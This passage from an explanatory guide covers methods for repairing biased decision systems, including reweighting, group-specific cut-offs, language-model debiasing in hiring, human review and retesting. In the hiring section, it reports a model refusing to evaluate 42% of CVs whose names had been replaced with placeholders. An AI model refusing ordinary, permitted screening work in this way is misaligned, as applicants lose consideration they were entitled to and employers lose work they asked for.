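Suppose a lender has 800 records from group A, of which 400 are favourable, and 200 from group B, of which 40 are favourable. Overall, 440 of the 1,000 records, or 44%, are favourable. If the outcome had nothing to do with group membership, 44% of each group's records would be favourable. For each combination of group and outcome, the weight is the number of records expected on that assumption divided by the actual number.

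| Records | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, favourable | 400 | 352 | 0.88 |
| Group A, unfavourable | 400 | 448 | 1.12 |
| Group B, favourable | 40 | 88 | 2.2 |
| Group B, unfavourable | 160 | 112 | 0.7 |

After weighting, 44% of each group's training data is favourable. This moves the trained model's selection rates closer together without making them equal. In Ionescu and colleagues' simulations, reweighting roughly halved the gap in selection rates. The method does not directly equalise error rates.

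*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes the extra weight as going to favourable records from underrepresented groups. That fits this example, but whether those records gain or lose weight depends on base rates, not group size. If 160 of group B's 200 records were favourable, each of those 160 would get a weight of 0.7.

The effect on individual applicants is easiest to calculate for logistic regression with group membership as an input. With plenty of data and a model that fits it well, reweighting multiplies each person's odds of a favourable outcome by the ratio of their group's two weights. This ratio is 2.2 ÷ 0.7, or 3.14, for group B and 0.88 ÷ 1.12, or 0.79, for group A. One group B applicant's predicted chance of repaying therefore rises from 40% to 68%, while one group A applicant's falls from 55% to 49%. With a 50% cut-off, the lender now accepts the first applicant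 and rejects the second.

Whether reweighting corrects an error or introduces one depends on facts that the formula does not use. Perhaps 100 people in group B were actually good risks, and prejudiced loan officers recorded 60 of them as bad ones. Or perhaps only 40 were good risks. The four counts, and therefore the weights, are the same in both cases. In the first case, reweighting moves group B's scores in the right direction, although the model still trains on 60 wrong labels. In the second, the model predicts a 68% chance of repaying for people whose actual chance is 40%. Only evidence from outside the dataset, such as a check of the original files, can show which case applies.

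In Ionescu and colleagues' simulations, where the labels were correct, the repair led to about 82 more missed people for every 10,000 members of a minority with the higher base rate. When the minority had the lower base rate, its share of missed cases fell by 11.2 points. With a decision tree, the gap between the two groups' rates of missed cases grew from almost zero to 4.3 points after the repair. A correction can also overshoot on new applicants, which may have happened with Amsterdam's reweighted model.

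### Different cut-offs for different groups

Setting a separate cut-off for each group is a more direct way to equalise an error rate. In the earlier benefits office example, the system wrongly flagged 5% of honest claimants in group A and 13.3% in group B. Suppose the office raises the score at which it investigates group B until that group's rate is also 5%, and the share of wrong claims it catches there falls from 80% to 60%. The office then investigates 50 fewer honest people in group B but misses 80 more wrong claims. The method requires accurate labels and knowledge of everyone's group.

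The legal objection to separate cut-offs is that two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their group. Since 1991, Title VII has barred American employers from using different cut-offs on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In Britain, a lower bar for one race would normally be direct discrimination against everyone else, though the Equality Act lets employers treat disabled people more favourably. An organisation can avoid the objection by moving the cut-off for everyone. If the benefits office investigated only higher scores in both groups, it would flag fewer honest people in each, though a gap between the groups would probably remain.

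Reweighting can have the same effect as setting separate cut-offs for each group. In the lending example, accepting everyone with a reweighted score of at least 50% is the same as using the original scores with cut-offs of 56% for group A and 24% for group B. A lawyer who objects to separate cut-offs may well object to this too. Leaving group membership out of the inputs avoids an explicit adjustment, but the weights then act through proxies. Ionescu and colleagues warn that the effect on each group may then be harder to predict.

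### Should outcomes be equal when base rates differ?

People who favour equal outcomes point out that a group's base rate often reflects how others have treated the group. Black Americans have historically been less likely to get a loan than equally qualified white applicants, and Ionescu and colleagues argue that there is no reason for a model to reproduce such decisions. Even accurate repayment records can reflect discrimination by employers. On this view, a lender that follows those records harms the victims of that discrimination a second time.

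The argument against requiring equal outcomes is strongest in medicine. Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, so referring equal shares of women and men for treatment would mean missing sick women, treating healthy men, or both. Equalising loan approval rates can also hurt the people it is meant to help, because a borrower who cannot repay ends up with a debt and a damaged credit record. In hiring, a careless employer can equalise selection rates by choosing the best male applicants and picking female applicants at random.

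Much of this disagreement is about whether the label measures the right thing, which a team can investigate. If the decision is about meeting a need and the label records that need accurately, equal selection rates are the wrong target, and it makes more sense to compare how many people in need the system misses in each group. If the labels are managers' opinions of their staff, a difference in base rates between groups is weak evidence of a difference in ability, and the employer should have to justify a gap in selection. Lending is harder because the repayment record can be accurate even when its causes are unjust. A cut-off cannot resolve that, but the lender could offer smaller first loans or ask for better evidence of what applicants can afford.

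### Repairs for language models

The easiest remedy for a language model is to add an instruction to the prompt to ignore race and sex. Such instructions failed in Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts. They tried four versions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles, and the gap in interview rates reached 15 percentage points for some combinations of model, instruction and company.

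Telling models to disregard name and gender also failed in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on 60 CVs in the standard Japanese format, each with 12 pairs of male and female names. Women's names raised the overall score by 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. The instruction reduced this advantage by only 0.02 points, which could be chance. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might work better. Asking for an explanation is no more reliable. When Tan and colleagues asked 18 models for brief reasons, the average gap between groups grew slightly, though some models improved.

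Removing names looks much more effective. In four of the models Hoffstedde and colleagues tested, it eliminated nearly all of the women's advantage. But this result was inevitable, because the male and female versions of each CV were identical without the names. Real CVs contain other clues, as did the CVs without names that Tan and colleagues used. The fifth model, GPT-4o, refused to evaluate 42% of the CVs in which software had replaced the name with a placeholder. An employer who had not tested the whole process might have lost those applications.

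Developers can also train the model further on examples of fair answers. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) did this with three small open models and 3,847 questions about gender. One question described a male and a female teacher and asked who was good at the job, and the model was trained to answer that it could not tell. Afterwards, the models gave more correct answers on average across nine characteristics, including race, age and disability. But on questions without enough information to answer, all three did worse on physical appearance, and one also did worse on disability and sexual orientation. The training and test questions were all multiple-choice and came from the same collection, so the study does not show whether the gains would carry over to hiring.

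The most promising results come from editing the model's internal representation of group membership. Each layer of a language model produces long lists of numbers as it processes text. Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and took the difference as the direction representing race. While the model was screening CVs, they moved every list along that direction to the midpoint between the two averages. They did the same for sex.

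These edits reduced bias even in the realistic prompts where instructions had failed. Across four open models, the remaining gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edits also reduced bias when a candidate's college was the only clue to race. Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small but by 3.7 for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models. The prompts still lacked detailed job descriptions, and the experiment compared only Black candidates with white candidates and men with women.

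An edit may also fail on a different task or model. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, used university admissions to locate a Gemma model's representation of race, then applied the edit to hiring, where it cut their measure of bias by 63%. In LLaMA 3.2, however, edits carried over from one setting to another did not meaningfully help.

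Editing a model requires access to its internals, which customers of a hosted commercial model do not have. These customers can remove names and irrelevant clues from their prompts, compare several models on those prompts, and choose the one with the smallest gaps between groups. Instructing the model to avoid bias does little harm, but it does not replace testing. Even a model that passes may change later. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found that models with no racial gap in mortgage decisions still held information about race, and that strengthening this information could reverse the decisions.

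### Sending cases to people or narrowing the use

If the team cannot repair the model, it can limit which cases the model decides. A common method is to send scores near the cut-off to a person. This catches uncertain cases, but a model trained on biased labels may score a well-qualified woman far below the cut-off. Lenders designed a system that looks for discrimination instead. It learns which subgroups are at risk, compares individuals in them with similar people, and withholds any prediction that looks discriminatory. It then sends the case to a human expert with an explanation.

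Both methods assume that the reviewers decide more fairly than the system, and the team has to test that assumption. They can also create a new inequality in waiting times. If 30% of disabled applicants and 10% of others go to a caseworker, and caseworkers take three weeks, disabled applicants will wait longer on average. The organisation should have enough staff before it starts, and should measure waiting times by group.

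Narrowing the use means keeping the system only for the work on which it passed. The council could let its system approve heating grants but not refuse them, and have caseworkers decide the rest. No one would then be refused a grant by software alone. A busy manager might later extend the system to refusals without a new test, so the developers should disable that function.

### Retesting the repaired system

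The retest needs new cases and the original pass mark. It should cover every group and combination of groups in the test plan, including those the repair did not target. Paraschou and colleagues cite earlier research on conventional models in which repairs aimed at one characteristic reduced fairness on others in 57.5% of scenarios on average. The team should also compare each group's error rates before and after the repair, because a gap can close when errors rise for the better-served group.

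Testing a repair for label bias requires a test set with better labels than the training data. Lenders built a public dataset for this purpose, with a fair and a biased version of each decision. Developers can train a model on the biased version, apply a repair, and measure how well the model predicts the fair one. This helps them compare repairs, but a repair that works on this dataset may not work on a bank's own records.

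Each retest gives an unfair system another chance to pass by luck. If the system has a 20% chance of passing any one test, and five attempted repairs change nothing, the chance that it passes at least one of the five retests is 67%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and reserve a final set of cases that nobody uses until the developers think they have finished.

### Deciding not to deploy

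Some failures justify abandoning the system. The organisation may have no trustworthy label for what it wants to know, or no way to test how the system treats a group that could suffer serious harm. The only effective repair may be unlawful. If the test plan listed results that would end the project, the organisation should end it when those results occur, because there will always be another repair to try.

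The decision also depends on what the system would replace. Suppose the council's caseworkers wrongly refuse 6% of eligible disabled applicants and 3% of other eligible applicants, while the system would wrongly refuse 5% and 1%. Adopting the system would reduce wrongful refusals by 1 point for disabled applicants and 2 points for others, so both groups would benefit but the gap would widen from 3 points to 4. A better choice than adopting it fully or rejecting it is to let the system approve applications and send the rest to caseworkers. An eligible applicant would then be refused only if the system failed to approve the application and a caseworker also made a mistake.

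If no limited use of the system is safe enough, staff continue to make the decisions, with whatever bias they already have. The test results can still help them. If both the system and the caseworkers reject applicants who stayed in a refuge, the council can rewrite the residence rule in plainer words and retrain its staff. The council should also record what evidence it would need to reconsider the system, such as verified decisions for 500 disabled applicants, so that a new manager or vendor cannot revive the project without that evidence.
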